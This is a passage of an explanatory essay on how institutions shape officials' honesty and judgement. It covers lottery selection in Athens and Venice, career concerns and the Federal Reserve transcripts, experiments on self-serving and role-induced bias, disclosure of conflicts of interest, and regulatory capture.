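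The effect of a pay rise on who applies for public jobs depends on who has been staying away. In Mexico, these were able people with better-paid alternatives, while in Denmark they were dishonest people. A country that copied a less corrupt country's salaries, but where corruption was more rewarding, would not necessarily get the same applicants.

Governments can also choose among the people who apply. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), by Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee, reports an experiment in Zambia, where the government was recruiting health workers for rural areas. In some districts the recruitment drive stressed the chance of a career. This attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference was among the less talented applicants, who were unlikely to be hired. The people hired were more talented than those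 hired elsewhere and just as public-spirited. They did the job better, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25%. These results concern effort more than honesty, and a selection panel would find honesty harder to judge.

### Choosing officials by lot

Brennan and Buchanan argue that elections should tend to favor the people who most want power over others. If a government auctioned a monopoly, they reason, the highest bidder would probably be whoever planned to exploit it most, and candidates for office similarly bid with money, time and effort. Some candidates fight hard because they care about a good cause, but Brennan and Buchanan doubt that there are enough of them.

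When officials are chosen by lot, nobody can win office by promising favours, and nobody owes their position to a patron or a donor. An official who can't serve again also has no reason to pander. The draw doesn't change what officials can gain once in office, so they may still take bribes.

Classical Athens filled most of its offices by lot. Its Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the business of the citizens' assembly, had fifty members from each of ten tribes. They served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice in a lifetime. Jurors came from a yearly panel of 6,000, and in the fourth century BC the Athenians assigned them to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so a litigant didn't know whom to bribe. As further safeguards, magistrates had to pass a formal examination before taking office and submit accounts on leaving it.

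Venice used lots to choose the electors, who then voted for the doge, its head of state. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, each election began with the Great Council, the assembly of the nobility. A draw picked thirty of its members, and another draw reduced them to nine. Several more rounds followed.

| Chosen by lot | Whom they elected |
|---|---|
| 9 of the first 30 | 40 new electors |
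| 12 of those 40 | 25 new electors |
| 9 of those 25 | 45 new electors |
| 11 of those 45 | 41 final electors |

The final 41 elected the doge, who needed at least 25 votes. A family that wanted to buy the office had to influence the 41, but nobody knew who would choose them until the last drawing of lots. Bribing likely electors in advance therefore meant paying many people who would never vote. Votes held between the draws kept the selection from being left entirely to chance. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007), a mathematical analysis by Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann, found that the procedure gave minorities some chance while favouring candidates with broad support.

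How well a lottery works depends on who is in it. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 would abuse an office. A draw from the whole town picks one of these people one time in ten. If only 40 of these 100 and 60 of the others volunteer, a draw among the volunteers picks an abuser four times in ten. Drawing from everyone but letting people refuse has the same result, because those who would not have volunteered will decline. Only compulsory service, as for juries, avoids this, and it puts people in office who do not want to serve.

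The oldest objection to choosing officials by lot is that chance ignores ability. According to Xenophon, Socrates's accusers complained that he called it foolish to choose rulers by lot, when nobody would choose a ship's pilot or a builder that way. The Athenians partly agreed. They elected their generals and let them serve repeatedly, and they gave most allotted work to boards, often of ten men, where one incompetent member did less damage. Lots suit jobs that an ordinary person can learn quickly or that call for judgement about what is fair, but not jobs that need technical expertise, such as inspecting a dam.

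Inexperienced officials with short terms also depend on their staff. A clerk who has run the office for twenty years knows where the files are and which options to present or leave out, and was not chosen by lot. The Athenians seem to have seen the danger. In one speech, Lysias mentions a law that barred a man from serving the same board twice as under-clerk. This kept clerks from entrenching themselves, but it also meant that boards lost their experience.

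Modern assemblies chosen by lot have the same problem. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018, had 99 members chosen at random to match the population. The Irish parliament set its main topics, and the government chose its chair, a judge. The organisers helped select the experts who spoke to the members. Members could question the speakers and ask for more information, but they met only at weekends and most were new to the subjects. A longer term would have given them more time to learn, but it would also have given others more time to try to influence them.

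## Status, reputation and legacy

An official chosen by lot for a single short term has no election to win and no patron to repay, but still has colleagues, neighbours and a later career to consider. Officials with fixed pay and tenure also still care what other people think of them. A judge with a job for life may want a seat on a higher court, or may want other lawyers to admire her judgments. Levy (2005) notes a surge of articles that count citations to judges' opinions in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*.

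Some officials also want to be remembered well, a legacy motive that Maskin and Tirole include in their model. Later generations can't reward these officials, but they often know how a decision turned out, so the officials have some reason to care about results that appear long after their last election.

### The good opinion of others

*Esteem* is other people's good opinion. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) also count escaping other people's bad opinion as esteem. They were answering social theorists who doubted that norms could solve problems such as litter. These theorists argued that if nobody will take the trouble to keep the street clean, nobody will take the trouble to scold people who drop litter either.

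Brennan and Pettit reply that nobody needs to scold anyone, because people care what others think of them even when the others say nothing. People often know that somebody is watching, and their behaviour affects what the watcher thinks. Suppose a harbour master pockets a fee and realises that the clerk at the next desk saw him. The clerk has already penalised him by thinking less of him, without effort or expense. He could bribe her to keep quiet or to flatter him, but not to think well of him, because people don't choose their opinions in that way.

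Esteem depends partly on comparison. Brennan and Pettit argue that a careless dog owner attracts more disapproval in a town where most owners clean up after their dogs than in one where few do. Similarly, an inspector who takes bribes loses a lot of esteem in an honest office and much less in a corrupt one, so the fear of losing esteem deters bribery least where bribery is most common.

People also give esteem only for what they notice. According to *The Economy of Esteem*, it depends on how a person's performance, publicity and presentation compare with other people's. An official can therefore gain esteem by doing the job better or by getting more attention for the same work, although the extra attention doesn't benefit the public.

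Publicity can backfire, because people think less of behaviour that they believe is meant to impress them. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2018) similarly argues that good deeds done to improve a firm's reputation earn it little esteem. This discourages officials from showing off when observers can guess their motive, but it also gives them a reason to hide that motive. Brennan and Pettit distinguish esteem of this kind from a reputation for results, such as meeting deadlines, which people can pursue openly.

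### Working to look able

*Career concerns* are the incentives an official has when future rewards depend on how able others think the official is. Holmstrom explained in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) how these incentives can make people work hard without a bonus.

Suppose a new roads commissioner's result each year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. The town expects an ability of 50 and an effort of 10, for a result of 60, but she scores 64. The town can't tell whether the extra 4 came from ability or luck. If ability varies between commissioners as much as luck varies between years, its best guess is that each contributed half, so it raises its estimate of her ability to 52.

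If she had put in 4 fewer units of effort, she would have scored 60 and the estimate would have stayed at 50. The town can't see her effort, but it can work out how hard a commissioner in her position would try and allow for that, so her hard work doesn't mislead anyone. She works hard because the town would mistake slacking for a lack of ability.

The first year's result also affects later estimates, with a weight of one third after two years, one quarter after three, and so on. If each point of estimated ability is worth the same to her every year, and her career is long, she works until the cost to her of one more unit of effort equals

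β/2 + β²/3 + β³/4 + …

where β is the value to her of a gain next year compared with the same gain now. With β at 0.8 the sum is about 1.01. After nine years, the town knows her well, a tenth result has a weight of only one eleventh, and the sum has fallen to about 0.28. In general, the weight of a result after s years is h/(H + sh), where H measures how certain the town already was about her ability and h how clearly one result reveals it.

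Career concerns motivate new officials more than experienced ones, and they motivate everyone more when results reveal ability more clearly. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmstrom's mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

The commissioner's desire to look competent helps the town because she can look competent only by producing better results. Officials who give opinions or choose between policies may have an easier way to look competent than producing better results.

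### Keeping doubts quiet

Suppose a committee must decide whether to cut interest rates or hold them, and everyone initially thinks there is an 80% chance that holding is right. Each member then studies the economy alone. Half the members always read the evidence correctly, the others are right only half the time, and nobody knows which kind they are. A member's own reading is therefore right three times in four.

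One member reads the evidence as favouring a cut, which lowers her estimate of the chance that holding is right from the initial 80% to 57%. Suppose observers take members at their word and later find out which choice was right. They will then put the chance that a member is able at two in three if she was right and at zero if she was wrong. On average, they will give her a 29% chance of being able if she speaks up for a cut and a 38% chance if she says that the evidence favours holding, so she keeps her doubts to herself.

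If a member who had found evidence for a cut were deciding alone, ignoring it would do no harm, because holding would still be more likely to be right. But if three members had each found such evidence, a cut would be right 87% of the time, and none of them would say so. The committee would then fail to pool what its members know, which is its purpose.

Scharfstein and Stein showed in 1990 that people who are unsure of their own expertise tend to choose the same action, because none of them wants to be the only one who was wrong. According to later work by Ottaviani and Sørensen, experts who don't know their own ability conform, while those who know it well may exaggerate their own information to seem confident.

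### Judges who want to look clever

Levy models a judge who knows her own ability. Earlier decisions by other courts, which do not bind her, point to one ruling and are right with probability q. Her own reading of the law is right with probability t, which measures her ability and lies between one half and 1. The losing side can appeal, at some cost, and the higher court always finds the right answer. The judge cares only about how able she seems to the people who decide promotions. They aren't legal experts, so they learn for certain whether she was right only if there is an appeal.

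Able judges have more reason to trust their own reading over earlier decisions, so going against those decisions makes a judge look able. Less able judges want to look able too. Suppose the earlier decisions have a 90% chance of being right, and a judge whose own reading is 70% reliable disagrees with them. The earlier decisions then still have a 79% chance of being right. If there were no appeals, a judge who only wanted the right answer would go against them only if her own reading were more than 90% reliable. Levy's careerist judge goes against them whenever her reading's reliability is above a cut-off, which never exceeds 62.5% however strong the earlier decisions are, so she would go against them in this case.

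The figure of 0.625 depends on the assumption that ability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Levy proves that careerist judges depart from earlier decisions too often when those decisions are strong or appeals are expensive, and finds the same result numerically in the remaining cases.

Losing parties are more likely to appeal against a ruling that departs from earlier decisions, and a reversal damages the judge's reputation. In Levy's model, this threat deters the least able judges from such rulings, but many judges of middling ability still risk them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, similarly treats appeals as a threat to adjudicators who would stray too far from socially desirable decisions.

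Expert evaluators would make the problem worse. If senior judges can tell whether a ruling was right without waiting for an appeal, a weak judge can't avoid scrutiny by following earlier decisions, so she has less reason to follow them. Levy concludes that society may do better if well-meaning outsiders choose which judges to promote. This conclusion is only about the quality of current rulings, and Levy leaves open which method picks better judges.

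Making earlier decisions binding has a similar effect. If the higher court sometimes reverses a correct departure from precedent, a reversal no longer proves that the judge was wrong. It therefore damages her reputation less, and more judges depart from precedent.

### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Since the 1970s its staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, while the congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members assumed that future ones would be published too. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity could reduce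 the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used this surprise to study how publicity changes discussion. They compared what the 19 members serving at the time said before and after the discovery, between 1989 and 1997, using software to sort their words into topics. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present their prepared views of the economy. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, with less time to think.

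In the policy discussion, the average member spoke about 30% more words after the discovery but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have replaced some of their back-and-forth with prepared speeches. But the economy was also changing, and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Everyone faced the same economy, but newer members had more to gain or lose from what outsiders thought of their ability. The table shows how much more newer members changed their behaviour than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed did, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

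| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Use of figures | +48% | +78% |
| Statements | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions | no clear difference | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Newer members also covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower one when discussing policy. This fits both predictions about career concerns, since they seem to have prepared more and taken fewer risks in open debate. The researchers found no systematic difference when they repeated the comparison with an invented date in 1990, so the pattern probably did not come from an older trend.

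The evidence on disagreement is weaker than the evidence on preparation. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members raised. When they used a record of dissent compiled by someone who had read the transcripts, newer members again appeared to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Meade and Stasavage found that members in general disagreed with the chairman less often after 1993.

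To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members took up the topics that newer members raised, as they should have if the newer members were bringing better information. The newer members' influence increased, both within meetings and from one meeting to the next, and the increase between meetings extended to Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But members can take up a topic without learning anything true about it, and the researchers say that the finding alone doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

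### Whom to tell, and when

Publishing everything immediately gives officials the strongest reason to prepare, but also to avoid saying anything that might look foolish. The Bank of England publishes only part of its discussions. By custom, members of its rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of each meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve, because members do their thinking before the second day, so publishing that day's transcript can't stifle much. But the public can't find out whether a member who read out a confident statement had been full of doubts the day before.

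Delay in publishing records also weakens accountability. The presidents of the Fed's regional banks serve five-year terms, so with a five-year delay, a president comes up for reappointment before the public can read any records from that term.

Open meetings may also push the real discussion elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before each meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left the governors out, so these visits are unlikely to explain their findings. But a stricter rule on publishing meetings might well lead to more visits.

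A secret vote lets a member support an unpopular option without standing out. It also makes votes harder to buy, because the buyer can't check how the member voted. Athenian jurors voted secretly with bronze discs that they could hold so that nobody saw which one they dropped in the urn. But under a secret vote, nobody can tell a member who has read the papers from one who hasn't, or hold either of them responsible. Open votes show who decided what, but they strengthen the biases members already have. Members who are unsure of their ability conform more, and those who are sure of it may take contrary positions more often.

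Anonymous opinions also limit what judges can personally gain or lose from a ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment without publishing dissents, so a judge can't win personal fame by departing from an earlier case, and a government can't easily punish a judge for a ruling it dislikes. But outsiders can't recognize a careful judge's work, and the public loses dissenting arguments that might have persuaded a later court.

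Evaluators could judge how an official reached a decision as well as whether it turned out to be right. In the interest-rate example, the member who had found evidence for a cut kept quiet because observers would judge her only by the outcome. If they could read her analysis, they might see that it was sensible given what she knew, even if holding rates steady then proved right. But this requires evaluators with enough expertise and time to read the analysis, and officials can learn to make their work look thorough. Newer members of the Fed's committee quoted more figures once they knew people would read the transcripts, and a member could do that without understanding the economy any better.

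## Self-serving judgement that officials do not notice

An official who hides her doubts to protect her reputation usually knows what she is doing, but private interests can also affect a decision without the official noticing. *Self-serving bias* is an unnoticed tendency to judge facts or fairness in one's own favour. An inspector who takes £1,000 to pass an unsafe house is corrupt. Another inspector may pass the same house because the builder is an old friend, and the cracks in the walls look less serious to him than they would if a stranger had built the house. He may sincerely believe he treated the builder like anybody else.

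Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the trouble with conflicts of interest to this kind of unintentional bias, which affects well-meaning professionals too. After a series of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. The theory explains why professionals often don't realise how far such conflicts have compromised them.

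If they are right, there is a limit to what pay and penalties can do. The argument is that penalties deter people only from acts they know to be wrong, and that biased officials believe they are impartial, so penalties can't deter biased decisions. A wage premium that stops the first inspector from taking the bribe would not affect the second, because he doesn't think he is risking his job. Both premises are only partly true.

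### One case file, two opinions

In the early 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, a judge's award would apply and they would have to pay legal costs. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded. The actual award was $30,560. McAdams (1998), in a survey of experiments on law, reports that plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 higher than defendants', although both sides knew they had read the same pages. The settlements that plaintiffs considered fair were $17,709 higher.

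The same team then varied when students learned their roles. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that students earned a dollar for a guess within $5,000 of the award, so they had a small reason to be accurate. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned them afterwards. In the second group, the two sides' guesses did not differ. The bias therefore seems to arise while people take in the evidence. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had already found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

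The effect on settlements may be smaller than these numbers. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis comparing an effect with no effect favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, because the results were in the same direction and the students' slanted weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. That reading is generous, and the original 22-point difference is probably too large.

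There is firmer evidence that a role affects people's opinions. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students worked on an insider-trading case in groups of three, randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue against it, or act as judge. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The judges fell in between. Most groups had spent 40 minutes or less on the case.

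Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because the bias persists after people have given up the role and any reason to favour it. People may find it hard to set aside an argument they have just made. If so, an official can form a biased opinion without having a private stake in the matter.

Studies of students can't show how much self-serving judgement matters in real disputes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own. The unions named better-paid districts than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the lists differed more. But both sides may have given answers that suited their bargaining position rather than what they believed, and the study was not an experiment, so it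 can't establish that the differences caused the strikes.

### What biased people know about their bias

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can put a partisan view aside when they have a reason to. They divided 112 people into groups of four, each made up of a company's seller, a potential buyer, and an agent advising each of them on its value. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

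The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups' valuations. In a second experiment with another 112 people, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were.

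Biased people may believe they are nearly impartial and still suspect some bias in themselves. Some may prefer not to look closely. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin gave people one task at which they succeeded and another at which they failed. Those who then rated the first task as more important also cheated on a set of maths problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. Such cheating lies somewhere between corruption and honest error, and a rule that removes the excuse should reduce it.

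An official who suspects that he may be biased can also respond to a penalty. Suppose a town will fine a valuer £1,000 if his valuation of a friend's land turns out to be skewed. The true chance of this is 40%, and a second opinion costing him £200 would correct any skew. If he knew the true chance, he would expect the second opinion to save him £400 in fines, and he would buy it. If he thinks the chance is 10%, he expects it to save him only £100, so he does not buy it. A fine above £2,000 would change his mind, but no fine would do so if he were certain that he was fair.

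Large fines also punish valuers who make honest mistakes, and they require somebody who can recognise a skewed valuation. It is easier to penalise conduct that the official can't fail to notice. The valuer may not know whether friendship has affected his judgement, but he knows who his friends are, and the town can dismiss him for valuing their land at all. The American rule that disqualifies judges who own even one share in a party works the same way.

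The experiments also don't rule out that larger rewards for accuracy would have helped. The agents could earn only an extra $3, or $6 if they placed the bet and won it. But a larger reward can only make people try harder, and that effort may be misdirected if they don't know what they have left out.

### Auditors and aid officials

Auditors have professional training and a legal duty to be independent, so they might resist a bias that affects students. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. The auditors' own figures for each case did not differ significantly between the two groups.

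The gap is modest, but the auditors only had to imagine a client, and a real client can take its business elsewhere. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Removing the auditor's financial interest may not be enough. In the experiment with buyers and sellers, some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped their client would reward them with further work. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, and even agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their client. With only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. But it suggests that a flat fee, which would stop the footbridge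 collector from profiting by a false record, would not make him neutral if he spent his days working for one side.

Political beliefs can also bias an official, and there the main stake is self-regard. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They borrowed a puzzle from Dan Kahan and colleagues about a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of those who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest number.

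Some staff saw this puzzle. Others saw the same numbers relabelled as results from places that had or had not raised the minimum wage, where the incomes of the poorest had risen or fallen. The researchers swapped the column labels for half of each group, so the correct answer varied. Staff interpreted the skin cream data correctly 65% of the time and the minimum-wage data 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

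This gap may be partly because the minimum-wage story is harder to follow. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence of bias. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage had hurt the poor, staff who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than staff with neutral views. When the data showed that it had helped the poor, staff who most strongly favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely than neutral staff to do so. Views about inequality did not affect answers about skin cream.

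These effects are fairly small, and one person's misreading need not become policy. Dercon (2016) warned in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* that the results do not mean the organisations themselves are biased. Individual mistakes could cancel out in an organisation whose staff held different views, but not in one where most staff shared the same politics.

### Whether power itself distorts judgement

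In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003), Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson argued that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint, while a lack of power makes them more alert to threats. If so, holding office could distort an official's judgement even when she has nothing to gain from a decision.

Keltner often illustrates the idea with an experiment in which researchers put students in groups of three and randomly chose one to lead. When a plate of biscuits arrived, the leaders were more likely than the others to take a second one. The study remained an unpublished manuscript, and taking a biscuit is weak evidence about judgement.

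Other evidence has not held up. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project that repeated ten published findings at some twenty universities, did not reproduce this one. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that standing in a "powerful" pose changed people's hormone levels and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 participants in 2015 and found neither effect, and Carney later said she no longer believed the effects were real.

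*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis, reports two experiments in which leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that paid them more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, they were more likely to do this when they had more followers and more options to choose from. In the second, with 240, people who scored higher on honesty took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone, but this finding needs repeating in a larger sample.

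Leaders with more power were able to take more, which could explain these results without any distortion of judgement. The experiments are better evidence that discretion tempts people than that it changes their beliefs. Character may matter too. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, found that a feeling of power went with more selfish behaviour only among people for whom being moral was not an important part of their identity. On present evidence, taking a side distorts an official's judgement more than having power does.

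### When disclosure makes advice worse

A common remedy for a conflict of interest is to require the official to disclose it. The official keeps the stake, and the people who rely on the official can take it into account. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Some students estimated a jar's value after seeing it briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them a suggestion.

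When advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more if the estimate was high, they suggested about $20, or about $24 if the estimators also knew of this conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Disclosure therefore made the estimators less accurate and cost them money, while the advisers earned more.

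Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. They may also feel entitled to push their own interests once they have given fair warning, though this feeling needn't be conscious. Estimators could not tell how much to discount the advice, because knowing that an adviser has a stake doesn't show how much it has swayed the advice. If agents underestimate their own bias so badly, the people they advise are unlikely to know its size.

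Cain's later dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure also asked which organisational settings ease or worsen them, and later experiments have answered part of that question. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when somebody else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced biased advice when investors could also punish the adviser.

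Disclosure can improve advice when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let some advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and gave better advice. Disclosure rules may therefore help most by leading officials to give up conflicting interests before they make a decision. A minister who must publish a list of her shares may sell them first, but a town's only dentist who sits on its health board can't so easily give up his practice.

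### Warnings and second thoughts

Warning people about bias seems not to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, recall that when they told bargainers about self-serving bias, the bias stayed as large as before. The bargainers expected the other side to be biased but thought themselves immune. In two of his classes, Spamann reminded half of the students that they should now answer as neutral observers, and found no detectable effect.

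Moral reminders have a worse record. A 2008 experiment found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 25 laboratories repeated it for a 2018 report and did not find the effect. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in a form more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top rather than the bottom. The same researchers, with two others, could not repeat the result in 2020. A year later outside researchers found that the data from the 2012 paper's field experiment on car-insurance forms were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper.

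A specific task worked better than a warning. Babcock and colleagues asked half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained over the motorcycle accident. Of the pairs who did this, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. The gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award was also smaller, at $4,676 compared with $21,783. The sample was small, and the instructions told students that the judge's ruling often disappoints people, which may explain part of the effect. A town could nonetheless ask its planning officers to write down the best case against each approval, whether or not they thought they needed to.

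Talking to a colleague may help too. Banuri and colleagues gave their puzzles to 81 British government economists, who worked first alone and later in pairs. Accuracy on the puzzle about data rose by 12%, but this may partly reflect practice, since everybody had seen the question that morning.

### Remedies that do not depend on awareness

Separating roles means that nobody who has argued for a side also judges the matter. The evidence that arguing slants judgement within an hour supports this. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes similar effects in people who were assigned a role in a mock legal case and then gave their own verdicts. By the same reasoning, an accountant who has helped a company plan its books should not audit them. Separation takes more work, because a second person must learn the case. It also fails if the judge relies on a file that an advocate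 has selected, or if both answer to the same client.

Blinding keeps the official from knowing who will benefit. The students who didn't know their roles when they read the accident file were blinded in this way. A laboratory can test water from numbered bottles without learning which factory each came from. In *Hide results to seek the truth* (2015), Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended that scientists disguise their data until they have decided how to analyse it, as some physicists already do. A ministry could evaluate a favourite scheme by hiding from the analysts which towns had taken part. But blinding fails if the official can work out what was hidden, and some decisions depend on the fact that would be hidden. A judge needs to know an offender's record to pass sentence, and the record may be enough to show that the offender is a neighbour.

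Random assignment stops interested parties from choosing officials whose bias suits them, though it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose ten honest valuers would put a company at £10 million, £11 million and so on up to £19 million. If the company picks its own valuer and can guess who is generous, it gets £19 million, although nobody has lied. A random draw would give £14.5 million on average. Random assignment also lets outsiders detect bias that officials can't see in themselves, as it did with the federal judges who owned shares in a litigant's industry. Governments have tried assigning auditors randomly in field trials. A draw doesn't help if all ten valuers lean the same way, as they might if the company pays whoever is chosen.

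Officials can also commit to criteria before they see whom the criteria would favour. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005) that people choosing a police chief tended to decide that the job needed whatever the male candidate had, whether street experience or education. The preference for men disappeared when people settled the criteria first. The study concerned prejudice, but a minister could as easily redefine success to suit a scheme she had championed.

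Since 2000, researchers running large American heart trials have had to register in advance which outcome they will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, such as the quality of the standard treatments that new ones had to beat.

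Committing to criteria in advance works only if the people who set them don't already know whom the criteria will favour. According to Carnegie Mellon University, researchers found that physicians were biased when they judged rules on conflicts of interest, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger pattern. Fixed criteria also work badly in cases nobody foresaw. A town that has promised to judge every bridge by its cost per crossing will reject one that ten people a day need to reach a hospital, unless someone can make exceptions, and that person may have friends who would benefit from the bridge.

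## Independent regulators and capture

Regulators deal with the same few companies for years, so they have more chances than most officials to make friends in an industry, adopt its views and find their next job there. Legislatures often make regulators independent, but this usually protects them only against pressure from politicians.

### Independence in law and in practice

An agency has *formal independence* when the law limits politicians' power over it, for example by giving its heads long terms, restricting the reasons for dismissing them or letting it set its own budget. It has *actual independence* when outsiders do not steer its decisions in practice. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Martino Maggetti, 2007) compared 16 regulators in western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

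The American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, was long independent in practice but not formally. No statute expressly stops a president from dismissing its members, but this made little difference until 2026, as Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Other institutions have less independence in practice than the law gives them. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) uses reports on 118 central banks and finds that in an average year about one in ten was under political pressure, usually for lower interest rates.

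### What counts as capture

A regulator is *captured* when it regularly serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that this is normal, because industries seek regulation and get governments to run it mainly for their benefit. Suppose an import quota costs each of 50 million households £2 a year and brings ten companies £10 million each. The companies will pay for lawyers and campaign donations to keep it, but hardly any household will write a letter opposing it to save £2.

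Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most exposed to competition from lorries. But the theory does not easily explain why Congress removed most controls on air fares and road haulage between 1978 and 1980, although most airlines and hauliers wanted to keep them.

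Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people often infer capture merely because an industry likes a decision. They say an accuser must specify what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter had earlier shown why the first two can mislead. A drug regulator that cared only about safety would still tend to approve large, established companies' products sooner, because it knows more about those companies.

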